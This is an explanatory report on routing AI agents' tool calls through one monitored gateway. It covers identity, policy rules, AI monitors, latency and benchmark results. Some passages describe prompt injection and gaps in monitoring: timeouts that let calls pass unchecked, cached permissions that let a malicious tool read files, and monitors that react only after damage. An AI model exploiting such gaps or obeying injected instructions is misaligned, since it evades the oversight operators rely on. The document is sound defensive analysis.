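# Costs and failure modes of routing all AI agent actions through one monitored gateway

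## What a gateway does and why organisations use one

An agent gateway is a service that sits between AI agents and the outside systems they act on, such as databases, email, payment systems and code repositories. It receives each request an agent makes to those systems and can check, log, change or block the request before it takes effect. Organisations use gateways because watching one point is easier than watching every agent and every tool separately. However, the check delays each action, some legitimate actions fail it, and a fault or break-in at the gateway affects every agent that uses it.

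An agent here means an AI model that carries out a task over many steps. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a goal, selects a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. Nobody can review an agent in advance the way an engineer reviews a program, because the agent picks its tools while it runs. Each result also goes back into the text the model reads, so a customer's email or a line in a log file can change what the agent does next. Attackers exploit this by writing instructions into material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection.

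The request is a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such messages, introduced by the AI company Anthropic in late 2024. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) distinguishes three roles in it: the host is the application a person uses, the client is the component inside the host that handles the protocol, and the server offers the tools. To an agent, a gateway looks like another MCP server, with the real ones behind it. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits. Its release that month put the tool's name into the outer header of each message, so that a gateway can route or refuse a call without reading the body. The size of a payment is still in the body, so a gateway has to read the body to apply a rule about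 amounts.

### One refund, step by step

For example, a customer might tell a retailer's refund agent that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, requests a $40 refund, and emails the customer to confirm. The gateway handles each of these three tool calls separately, and only the refund call moves money.

The gateway first has to establish who is calling. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway for agents, and its *Policy Overview* uses a similar refund as an example. The call includes an identity token with a username and role, which the gateway combines with the tool's name, the order number and the amount. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, proposes a stricter scheme in which a token for the agent's software proves only which software is running. Each message from an authorised user must carry a cryptographic signature, and every tool call must refer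 to the latest message that the gateway has verified. If the customer's email claims that the store manager has approved $4,000, the claim confers no authority without such a signature.

The next component is the policy engine, which applies written rules to allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. In AWS's example, a rule lets the user "refund-agent" call the refund tool when the amount is below $500, so a request for $40 passes. Such rules are exact, but people make mistakes when writing them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the company's rule language, gives the business requirement as refunds of "$500 or less" but encodes it as less than $500. In a working gateway, this rule would stop a legitimate refund of exactly $500, an error known as a false block. When a request is referred to a person, the gateway must store it until that person decides. *OpenPort Protocol*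 (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, stores intended changes as drafts, which an administrator approves or rejects.

A $40 refund can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, for instance because a prompt injection caused it. Catching such cases requires a monitor, which is a program, often another AI model, that judges whether an action looks harmful. Rules can use these judgements too. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a rule may use a score for content safety or for signs of a prompt attack, which a separate service computes as the call comes in. A rule may also check earlier events in the same session, such as whether someone approved a transfer or whether the refunds so far are within a budget.

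If the call passes, the payment system requires a key, which the agent does not have. The gateway keeps the keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, an arrangement called credential brokering. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira that works this way. The agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile, which is a list of permitted tools. If the profile includes the tool, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the call before forwarding it. Otherwise, the gateway blocks the call, returns an error to the agent and logs the refusal.

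The gateway then forwards the call to the payment system. Some designs leave this step out. Kodathala's gateway returns only a verdict by default, though it can also forward calls. Returning only a verdict gives weaker protection because it relies on the agent's software to obey.

The payment system's reply passes back through the gateway, which can inspect it before the agent reads it. The reply may contain data the agent doesn't need, such as a card number, or text from outsiders that works as an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the gateway the AI equivalent of the gateways that companies already place in front of their programming interfaces, and lists removing sensitive data from tool-call traffic as one of its jobs.

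Last, the gateway records what happened. Podala Narasimha wants a single trace to link the original request, the model call, the tool call and any approval, so that an auditor who finds the $40 in the accounts can follow it back to the customer's email. Kodathala chains the log entries by putting a mathematical fingerprint of each entry in the next, which makes later alterations detectable. Kodathala notes that someone with enough privilege to rewrite the whole database can still escape detection unless the operator keeps a copy of the chain's latest fingerprint elsewhere. Although this description puts logging last, Kodathala's gateway writes the decision to the log before it returns the verdict.

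The email to the customer then goes through the same sequence under different rules, most obviously a rule about who may receive it.

### Checking before an action and reviewing after it

All the steps before forwarding happen before the money moves. An organisation can also let calls through and examine the log afterwards, and most gateways support both approaches. AWS's policy engine can either enforce its decisions or only log them, and AWS suggests the log-only mode for testing new rules. PayPal uses both approaches at once on its gateway for AI models. A control service holds each request until it has made a decision, while a metrics service receives a copy of the traffic without delaying it.

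How an action should be reviewed depends on how easily someone can undo it. Reviewers might later recover a mistaken $40 from the customer's card, but they cannot recall the email. Podala Narasimha, who writes about agents that manage computing infrastructure, recommends giving changes a form that a person can inspect and reverse, such as a proposed edit to a code repository. Someone can then review the change before it does any damage, though this works less well when a customer is waiting for an answer.

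### Tool gateways and model gateways

The word "gateway" covers two products. A tool gateway handles calls from agents to tools, as in the refund. A model gateway handles calls from applications to AI models, decides which models a team may use, counts the cost and screens outgoing text. PayPal has both. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model gateway, which in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and millions of requests a day, and which added a median of 4 milliseconds per request in the PayPal team's benchmark. The paper says that a separate platform, the MCP Hub, governs tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a PayPal service that puts more than 2,000 tools behind a single endpoint, and approvingly calls this arrangement a "governable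 chokepoint".

The model gateway and the tool gateway handle different parts of the refund. The model gateway carries the customer's emailed complaint, the instructions to the model and the model's reply, including its proposal to call the refund tool. PayPal's version also records which tools a model invokes. The payment goes through the tool gateway instead, which can stop it, but the call that arrives there may contain little more than an order number and an amount. A monitor there has to judge the refund without the complaint that prompted it, unless someone has arranged to send the context along.

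Some gateways are starting to handle both model calls and tool calls. Tuskira's product does, and Sasidharan and colleagues list extending their entry point to tool calls as work in progress. Until that extension is running, figures from PayPal's model gateway are good evidence of how a large shared gateway behaves, but only indirect evidence about agents' actions.

### The case for a single gateway

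Sasidharan and colleagues begin with what goes wrong when each application connects to each AI vendor directly. They name four problems:

- Credential sprawl: long-lived keys multiply across applications, and no central place exists to limit, replace or revoke them.
- Format lock-in: an application written for one vendor's interface needs new code before it can use another's.
- Ungoverned spend: costs build up per key and per vendor, with no budgets that match the organisation and no early warning.
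- Uneven governance and visibility: every integration logs in, records, limits and protects data in its own way.

These problems with models only partly carry over to tools. Scattered keys and uneven rules are almost the same problem for tools. Format lock-in mostly isn't, because MCP already gives tools a common format, with or without a gateway. Spending is a different problem because one agent may call a second, which calls a third, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a single request can turn into hundreds of tool calls within seconds. A gateway that handles all of these calls can slow them down.

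Protecting credentials is probably the most persuasive reason to use a gateway. Pogorelec describes a team that runs two commercial coding agents and a home-made ticket bot. Without a gateway, such a team usually copies its credentials into each agent's configuration file on every laptop and build machine, and anyone who obtains one of those files obtains the credentials in it. If the team uses a gateway, each file holds only a gateway key. A stolen gateway key is still useful to an attacker, but it gives only the access that the gateway allows.

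This also makes access easier to revoke. If the retailer decides that its refund agent is misbehaving, it can withdraw one key in one place instead of finding every copy. OpenPort's design checks for revoked and expired keys before any of the tool's own code runs.

Supporters also want one audit record. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of how agents prove who they are, lists "fragmented audit" among MCP's weaknesses, meaning that each tool's calls are logged separately and nothing connects a user's request to the actions it caused. It also notes that an agent logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without further checks. A central gateway can label each request, which helps attribute harm when several agents are involved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls such attribution "intractable" without one, but this is an overstatement, because separate systems can pass along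 a shared label if all their owners agree to do so. A gateway's main advantage here is that it doesn't need their agreement.

Supporters of uniform rules make two arguments. The first is that security and compliance teams can set limits without touching the agents' code, which AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stressed when the policy service went on general sale in March 2026. The second is that models differ widely in what they will refuse. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios drawn from real incidents with agents. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of the 15. The test was small, its author also built the gateway, and the result covers only calls that went through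 the gateway. Still, the comparison supports the argument that a retailer should be able to switch to a cheaper model without wondering whether its refund limit still holds.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. Guards and locked doors kept outsiders away but did nothing about a malicious user who was authorised to use the machine and could run programs on it. An agent influenced by a prompt injection is in much the same position, because it has valid access but serves someone else's purposes.

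Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper proof, must always be invoked, and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", so that people can be sure the analysis is complete. Anderson then assessed a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell machine, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so it was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

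Gateway designers can do much to meet the first two requirements. Kodathala puts the gateway, its rules and its keys on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. Podala Narasimha requires that there be no path around the gateway, and backs this up with network rules that let an agent reach only its AI model, the gateway and the service that looks up network addresses.

The size requirement is harder to meet. PayPal's model gateway, together with its administrative and identity services, has roughly 45,000 lines of Go and 7,000 of Rust (two programming languages), and it runs on top of Envoy, a large general-purpose program for handling network traffic. Lines of code are not the same unit as the instructions of 1972, but this is not a small system. The team relies on automated tests, including about 35,000 further lines for the Go part, which is a serious effort but still less than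 Anderson asked for.

Grouping the security functions in one or a few modules, as Anderson's plan required, is a partial remedy. Sasidharan and colleagues keep the decision about each request in a separate set of rules that has no side effects, while the rest of the gateway collects the facts and carries out the result. People can then test and inspect the rules separately. But the rules' decisions can only be as correct as the facts they receive, which come from the rest of the gateway, the larger part of the program. A monitor that is itself an AI model fits the third requirement even less well, since no one can analyse such a model thoroughly enough to be sure how it will judge every action.

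### Five principles, and where a shared gateway strains them

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing protection, five of which matter here. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. It is the principle a shared gateway serves best, because the simplest place to check all traffic is a single point that it must all cross. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because any change in authority must then reach every stored copy. Large gateways store many such copies. PayPal's fetches new rules at intervals and keeps the last good set if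 an update fails, so a withdrawn permission stays in force until the update arrives. The designers evidently know this, because the administrators' interface distinguishes the saved rules from those the gateway is enforcing.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, access requires explicit permission, so a case nobody anticipated is refused. AWS's rule language follows this closely, since a call that matches no rule fails and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Whether calls stop (fail closed) or pass unchecked (fail open) when the gateway itself breaks down is a separate choice. A central gateway makes the principle easy to apply everywhere, but a mistake in applying it can also take effect everywhere. In Tuskira's product, Pogorelec points out, a key that isn't tied to a profile lets the caller name its own, so anyone who steals such a key can ask for any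 profile.

The other three principles count against a shared gateway. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this because normal users do not try improper paths, so a flaw that opens one does not show up in normal use and somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line. Gateways grow instead, because a service that handles all traffic is the obvious place to put every new function. PayPal's also translates between vendors' formats, keeps budgets, sends warning emails and arranges requests so that vendors charge less for repeated text. These functions are useful, but together they add a lot of code around a yes-or-no decision.

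The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise whatever all users share and depend on. Each shared part is a possible path for information to leak from one user to another, and it has to satisfy everyone, which is harder than satisfying a few. Using one gateway for all agents does nearly the opposite. The retailer's refund agent may share it with a coding agent and a payroll agent, and a bug introduced with a feature for the coders could expose the payment key. Sasidharan and colleagues concede that centralising access "also concentrates risk", and call their gateway a high-value target because it handles credentials for every provider. *AI Identity* similarly notes that whoever compromises a server with many tools behind it gains the permissions of them all. The usual counter-proposal is to divide the checks among several smaller enforcement points.

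Psychological acceptability requires protection to be easy enough that users routinely apply it correctly, and to match how they already think about what they are protecting. Someone who has to translate a need into a very different language will make errors. The person who knows the retailer's refund policy is likely to be a manager in customer service, but the gateway needs that policy in code. AWS offers to translate plain English into rules and runs automated checks for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. This helps, but someone still has to judge whether the rule means what the manager meant, and AWS's own $500 example shows how easily the two can differ. PayPal's gateway lets developers keep the interfaces they know, warns them before they reach a spending limit, and tries new limits on real traffic before enforcing them. It also gives the same "not found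 or not available" answer for a model that does not exist and for one the developer is not allowed to use. This is a deliberate choice to keep restricted models hidden, but it means the developer cannot tell a typing error from a refusal.

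## How much delay a gateway adds

The delay a gateway adds to a tool call depends mostly on the kind of check it runs. Identity checks, written rules and simple content scans usually take a few milliseconds. An AI monitor can take from a fraction of a second to half a minute, and a human reviewer may take hours.

### Network, identity and rules

PayPal's benchmark of its model gateway is the most detailed measurement of a large gateway. Sasidharan and colleagues sent requests from simulated users through the gateway to a stand-in for an AI model, then subtracted the stand-in's fixed response time of 110 milliseconds (ms) from the total. Two instances (copies) of the gateway shared a load of 2,257 requests a second. The median overhead was 4 ms, and 99% of requests had an overhead of 11 ms or less. The second figure, the 99th percentile (p99), is a measure of tail latency, the delay of the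 slowest requests. Halving the load or doubling the number of instances changed these figures by at most 1 ms, and no request failed.

The real overhead is probably higher, for reasons mostly given in the paper. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could look it up in its cache instead of verifying it again. The load generator ran in the same cluster as the gateway, so requests did not travel far. The measurements covered authentication, finding the right model, fetching the provider's credential and rewriting the request, but not content scanning, which PayPal applies only to some uses.

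The measurement also stopped when the model began to respond, so it left out any delay after that point. This omission matters most for agents. By default, PayPal's gateway streams a model's reply without waiting for any outside service, but a tool gateway that scans a tool's result for injected instructions has to hold the result until the scan is finished.

PayPal's figures are for calls to models. For tool calls, Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built and timed an MCP gateway that hides tools from agents whose role does not cover them. When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway verifies the agent's identity token, works out which categories of tool the role permits, fetches the matching tools from a database and filters them once more. It checks permission again when the agent calls a tool. Over 1,000 requests on a single machine, the gateway's own processing took 1.5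 ms at the median, 2.5 ms at the 95th percentile and 4.4 ms at the 99th. The paper's headline figure of less than 2 ms therefore holds at the median but not at the 95th percentile or above.

Almost all of that time went on the database query, which took 1.4 ms at the median. Verifying the token took 0.05 ms, and applying the rules took about as long. The median was 2.8 ms with the trip between the client and the gateway included, so the network hop added roughly 1.3 ms even though both programs ran on the same machine. Uppala warns that real networks and heavier loads would add more. The published timings also cover only requests for the tool list, and an agent might make 200 tool calls after one such request.

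Checks can look much faster in a test program than they are in practice. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed three steps, first in a test program that kept everything in memory and then in a working product. Checking access rules took 1 to 2 microseconds in the test program but 1.3 ms in the product. Scanning for sensitive data went from 5 to 7 microseconds to 3.7 ms, and writing the audit record went from about 50 microseconds to 6.3 ms because the product writes to a database. Writing the audit record adds to the delay in any gateway that, like Kodathala's, records its decision before answering. The three steps in the product still add up to only about 11 ms, while the models in the test program typically took between 4.6 and 29 seconds for each round of work.

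Content scanning adds little delay when it only looks for patterns, such as the format of a card number. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured a mean of 0.24 ms and a p99 of 0.4 ms for such a scan. But the same number can be harmless or sensitive depending on the context, so PayPal adds a trained detection model for the uses that need it. Small models like this are slower than pattern matching. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured 0.15 seconds per step for Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier of a type that normally takes 10 to 50 ms took 1.9 seconds, mainly because the software that runs it was slow to start. According to the paper, a fix is expected.

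### Sessions and connections

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs in five regions. When each call is independent, the gateway takes about 2.8 ms on average, with a p99 below 3.3 ms, regardless of how many instances share the work.

Some tool servers, however, store data from earlier in a session, so the gateway must send each call to the copy of the server that holds that session. This raises the mean to 4.6 ms, three quarters of it spent managing the session. With four gateway instances, the mean rises to 16.3 ms, with a p99 of 56 ms, because calls from one session are spread over all four and often reach an instance that has to look up the session in a shared store. The Alibaba team is moving to a scheme that encodes the responsible instance in the session identifier, which the agent's software already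 sends with every request.

Connection handling, a simpler design choice, mattered even more. At first the gateway opened a new connection to the tool server for every call, initialised it, made the call and closed it. Each tool call therefore took three exchanges, and with four instances the slowest calls took more than 100 ms. Keeping the connections open cut mean latency by 51.7% and p99 latency by 56.5%, so about half the original delay came from connection handling rather than checking.

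### When a gateway saves time

Alibaba's gateway also makes some agents faster. An agent's model normally reads a description of every available tool before it chooses one, which takes time and uses tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for). The gateway instead lets the agent search for tools by describing what it needs to do, and returns the 15 best matches. The search combines similarity of meaning with exact matches on names, and takes 0.20 to 0.24 seconds.

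In a test on typical cloud-management tasks, choosing a tool took 55.7 seconds on average when the model read a list of 372 tools, and 6.2 seconds when it used the search. Token use fell by a factor of 24. An agent with that many tools would save more time on a single choice than thousands of passes through the gateway would add, but the refund agent, with only three tools, would save nothing.

The search can also miss the right tool. With 3,616 tools in the catalogue, the right one was among the top 15 results for 98.2% of requests, and the model then picked it 82.9% of the time, so about 81% of choices were correct overall. When the gateway returned only five tools, the model was better at picking the right one if it was there, but the search missed it more often, and overall accuracy fell to about 76%.

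Li and colleagues made several improvements after watching real use:

- Prerequisites: a user who asks for a load balancer may first need a network, which a search by meaning tends to miss. The gateway now works out such chains in advance and returns all the tools at once. When the model had to find the missing tools itself, it needed about one extra round per request and, with the large catalogue, still found the full chain only 56% of the time.
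- Repeated requests: in one sample of real traffic, ten groups of similar requests made up 80% of the total. Storing recent answers cut average latency by up to 60%.
- Bare identifiers: some users type only the identifier of a machine, which gives the search almost nothing to match. Having an AI model rewrite such requests first raised the share in which the right tool was among the top 15 from 80.8% to 99.7%, at the price of another model call.

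### AI monitors and human approval

AI monitors are hundreds of times slower than rules. *StepGuard* (2026) measured 0.6 seconds per check, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 1.2 seconds. The monitor in *SAFETY SENTRY* took 1.57 seconds, and the one in *Parallax* took 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 at the 99th percentile. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) measured 3.3 seconds. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor that reasons at length before answering took 33 seconds on average and more than 55 seconds for the slowest tenth of checks. These tests used different models, hardware and tasks, so small differences between their results mean little.

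Much of the variation in delay comes from how much text the monitor writes. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* comparison, Llama Guard wrote only a verdict, about three tokens long. The slower monitor wrote about 78 tokens, including a reason and, when it referred a decision to a person, a question for that person. This explanation may justify the extra 1.4 seconds if it saves the person from having to reconstruct what happened.

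Whether such a delay is tolerable also depends on how slow the agent already is. StepGuard's checks made up 7% of total task time, while each Safety Sentry check took 42% as long as the agent's own step. The long-reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* was slower than all three agents tested, whose turns took between 6 and 30 seconds. The paper's alternative reads the agent's internal states directly and takes microseconds, but a gateway that receives only tool calls has no access to those states.

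There seem to be no published measurements of how long people take to answer a request to approve a tool call. The nearest comparison is code review. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the internet company Cloudflare was often several hours. Approving a refund takes less thought than reading new code, but most of the wait is for someone to look at the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, explains how an application can store a paused task and resume it once the decision arrives. This lets the agent wait without using many computing resources, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the customer.

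### How the delay adds up

An agent often needs the result of one call before it can make the next. If it makes n calls in sequence and the gateway adds a mean delay of d to each, the total added delay is n × d. The table shows this total for a task with 200 calls.

| Step | Delay per call | Total for 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Network hop on one machine | about 1.3 ms | 0.3 s |
| Checking an identity token | 0.05 ms | 0.01 s |
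| Evaluating rules | up to 1.3 ms | up to 0.3 s |
| Scanning for patterns | 0.24 to 3.7 ms | 0.05 to 0.7 s |
| PayPal's gateway, core request path | 4 ms | 0.8 s |
| Small safety classifier (Llama Guard) | 0.15 s | 30 s |
| AI monitor | 0.6 to 33 s | 2 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Human approval | unmeasured, possibly hours | impractical for every call |

A gateway that adds 4 milliseconds per call delays a 200-call task by 0.8 seconds, which nobody would notice. A monitor that takes 2 seconds per call delays the same task by nearly seven minutes, which may be acceptable for a coding agent working overnight but not for a customer in a chat window.

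A long task is also likely to hit a rare delay. The chance that at least one of 200 calls is among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. This assumes that slow calls occur independently. In practice they tend to cluster, for instance while a server is overloaded, so fewer tasks have a slow call, but those that do may have several. With PayPal's figures this hardly matters, since a slow call is delayed by 11 ms instead of 4. It matters much more for an AI monitor with a deadline, or when an agent makes many calls at once and has to wait for the last to finish.

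All of these figures also assume that the gateway has capacity to spare. When calls arrive faster than it can process them, even briefly, they queue. In the simplest textbook model, with a single server and calls arriving at random, the average time a call spends at the server is

W = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time needed to process one call and ρ (rho) is the share of time the server is busy. At 50% load a call takes twice its processing time, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. At 90% load, then, a 4 ms check takes 40 ms, which is still tolerable. A 2-second monitor takes 20 seconds, and 200 such calls take more than an hour. Real gateways have many servers and cope better than this, but their delay also climbs steeply as they approach full load.

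PayPal's benchmark doesn't show where this climb begins, because the team stopped at 2,262 requests a second and makes no claim about behaviour near the limit. Alibaba runs its gateway well below the limit. In one production episode, the gateway added instances when processor use rose from about 20% to 30%, and response time stayed near 7 ms. But spare capacity at the gateway is not always enough. Response time spiked during the same episode because the tool servers behind the gateway had failed to scale up, which caused requests to pile up at the gateway.

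### Paying for fewer AI checks

Using the AI monitor only where rules can't decide reduces both delay and cost. If rules take d₁ per call, the monitor takes d₂, and a share f of calls goes to the monitor, the mean delay is d₁ + f × d₂. Agent-Sentry sends 3.1% of its decisions to the AI judge. At that rate, with a 4 ms rule check and a 2-second monitor, checking 200 calls takes about 13 seconds, compared with 400 if the monitor checks every call.

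Joos and Pradel give the most detailed account of what this saves. Their system protects coding agents and works below the level of a gateway, intercepting the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening or deleting a file. A single coding task produced about 28,000 requests. Sending every one to the AI judge would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours. Written rules settled almost 97% of them, and stored decisions settled nearly all the rest. The judge was left with 7.8 decisions per task, at $0.00048 each.

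Even so, tasks took an average of 108 seconds instead of 60, and AI costs rose by 38%, or about a third of a cent per task. The judge's decisions account for only about 25 of the 48 extra seconds, so the rest probably comes from intercepting so many requests and from the agent's reactions to refusals. An earlier system in the same comparison, AgentSentinel, made about 64 AI checks per task and more than quadrupled time and cost.

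Stored decisions can also let attacks through. In one test, the judge let a harmless command read a file about the processor and extended the permission to the whole system folder that contained it. A malicious tool later read a different file in that folder without any check, though that file was nearly worthless to an attacker. Such errors accounted for 2 of the 36 attacks that succeeded, out of 340 attempted. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of storing the results of earlier checks because of this problem.

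*PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a monitor in simulated airline customer service. The monitor checks actions that change something, such as a booking, against the airline's policy. It added 13 seconds per task with one model and 45 with the slowest of the three tested, including the time agents spent correcting blocked actions. Over 200 simulated conversations, the total cost rose from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT 5.4 and from $47.07 to $50.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an increase of between one and two cents per conversation. For a company handling refunds, the customer's extra wait is probably a bigger problem than the added cost.

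The large AI companies limit the amount of review in different ways. OpenAI's coding agent runs most commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little damage. An AI reviewer checks only the commands that need to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer rejected seven. The paper acknowledges that this approach "sacrifices speed for security" compared with giving the agent full access.

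Anthropic checks each action of its coding agent in two stages. A classifier first produces a single token, block or allow, and reasons at length only if that token is block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check uses "a small number of extra tokens per tool call", and in August 2026 the company stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for them. Anthropic still pays to produce the tokens but evidently considers the cost small enough to absorb.

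Both systems replaced human approval, which takes longer than an AI check. OpenAI's sessions now stop for a person about 200 times less often than when users approve each request themselves. Anthropic found that business customers who had adopted its automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes, though heavier users may have been more likely to adopt it, so the AI check may not explain the whole difference.

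### Checking before, during or after the action

A gateway can check an action before it runs, while it runs, or afterwards. Only checking beforehand can prevent every harmful action that the check recognises, but it adds the check's full delay to every call.

Products that check an agent's actions before they run often set a deadline for the check. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a company can connect an outside security service that has one second to approve or block each tool call. According to Microsoft's developer guide, if the service doesn't answer in time, the agent proceeds as if the call had been approved. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a security vendor's guide to the same connection, describes a setting that determines whether a late answer allows or blocks the call, so Microsoft may have changed this behavior.

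With a one-second deadline, StepGuard and Llama Guard would normally answer in time on the hardware used in their tests, but the monitors in *Agent-Sentry*, *SAFETY SENTRY*, *Parallax* and *AgentBouncer* would usually be late. If late answers count as approval and a monitor misses the deadline on 1% of calls, a task of 200 calls has an 87% chance of including at least one unchecked action. OpenAI's guide recommends instead that agents doing security work stop if a review times out.

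Running the check at the same time as the action reduces the delay. If the tool takes one second and the monitor two, the agent waits two seconds instead of three. By default, OpenAI's software kit for building agents starts the agent while it is still screening the user's request. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the agent may already have run tools by the time the request fails the check. Developers can switch to a blocking mode, in which the agent starts only after the request passes. OpenAI recommends this mode when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky.

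Some actions can safely start before the gateway finishes checking them. *SPECMEM* (2026) gives a rule for a related technique, which speeds agents up by running a predicted tool call before the system has confirmed the prediction. It marks a tool as safe to run early if the tool only reads data or if its effects can be held back or reversed. Calls with irreversible effects, such as transferring money, wait for confirmation. The same rule would suit a gateway, but calls to outside services should also wait, because even a request to read a web page can leak a secret if the agent has put the secret in the address.

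Reviewing actions afterwards adds no delay in principle, but even a quick reaction can come too late. AgentSentinel watches what programs do and shuts them down when its AI model flags their behavior. In Joos and Pradel's tests, 24 of the 340 attacks took full effect and another 37 took partial effect even though AgentSentinel shut the program down. In one of these cases, a malicious tool had already deleted a system file by the time AgentSentinel correctly judged the deletion harmful. Reacting afterwards isn't necessarily faster either, since AgentSentinel slowed its agents more than AgentBouncer did.

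An organisation can decide for each tool whether an action must wait for the monitor's approval. In the broken lamp example, the gateway could let the agent look up the order while the monitor reviews the request, and hold back the result until the monitor approves it. The refund and the email would each have to wait for approval. If each review takes two seconds, those two steps would add about four seconds to the customer's wait.

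## How a gateway's tool list affects task success and cost

A gateway also determines which tools an agent sees and how it finds them. A long list of irrelevant tools lowers a capable model's task success by only a few percentage points, but it can multiply the tokens used on every turn by almost thirty. Letting the agent search for tools avoids most of that increase, though weaker models often fail at the search. These findings come from comparing gateways with each other, and no published study seems to have compared the same agent with and without a gateway.

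### Flattened and hierarchical gateways

When a task starts, the agent's software asks the gateway for a list of tools and puts their descriptions into the model's context, the text the model reads on every turn. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides gateways into two types by how they answer this request. A flattened gateway returns a single list of every tool from every connected server. A hierarchical gateway returns only a few functions, which the agent uses to find tools and fetch the descriptions it needs.

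Suppose the retailer's refund agent shares a gateway with a coding agent and a payroll agent. If the gateway presents all its tools in one flat list, the refund agent's model gets descriptions of the order lookup, refund and email tools along with hundreds of others, such as tools for merging code or changing salaries. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, so the gateway puts the server's name in front of each tool's name. The model can call the refund tool straight away, but all the descriptions stay in its context for the whole task, even while it writes the customer's email.

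Redpanda's *MCP Gateway*, a guide to a commercial product, describes a hierarchical design in which the gateway first offers only two tools, one for searching and one for running short scripts. The refund agent would search for "refund", receive the description of the refund tool, and call it. Each search takes an extra exchange between the model and the gateway, so Redpanda advises against this design for fewer than five tools, or where speed matters more than token costs.

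The script tool can save some of that time. The agent could write one script that looks up the order and issues the refund, without returning to the model in between. Redpanda estimates that such a script can replace three exchanges and cut the time from 3–5 seconds to 1–2. But the refund would go out before the model could check the order for anything unusual. Redpanda recommends scripts only for steps that need no judgement from the model.

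A gateway can also shorten the list by leaving out tools the agent is not allowed to use, as Uppala's gateway does. The refund agent would then see only its own three tools, and the choice between the two designs would hardly matter.

### What GatewayBench found

GatewayBench contains 524 tasks. Of these, 450 take place in simulated systems for customer relations, finance and travel. Of those 450, 150 are ordinary tasks and 300 include an attack. The other 74 are ordinary tasks that use real MCP servers to manage code repositories, control a browser or find locations. A program judges each task by checking the final state of the system.

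Zheng and colleagues imitated a crowded catalogue by adding 500, 1,000 or 1,500 tools from a pool of 11,118 real tool descriptions. The added tools only returned errors. An AI model had filtered out every server related to the task, so calling an added tool was always a mistake.

The team tested four flattened gateways (AWS's AgentCore, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX) and three hierarchical ones (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost). They used three agents: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK (a kit for building agents), and GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw (a personal agent). The table shows mean success rates on the 150 ordinary tasks in the simulated systems.

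| Agent | Gateway type | No added tools | 1,500 added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Flattened | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Hierarchical | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Flattened | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Hierarchical | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Flattened | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Hierarchical | 71.8% | 68.0% |

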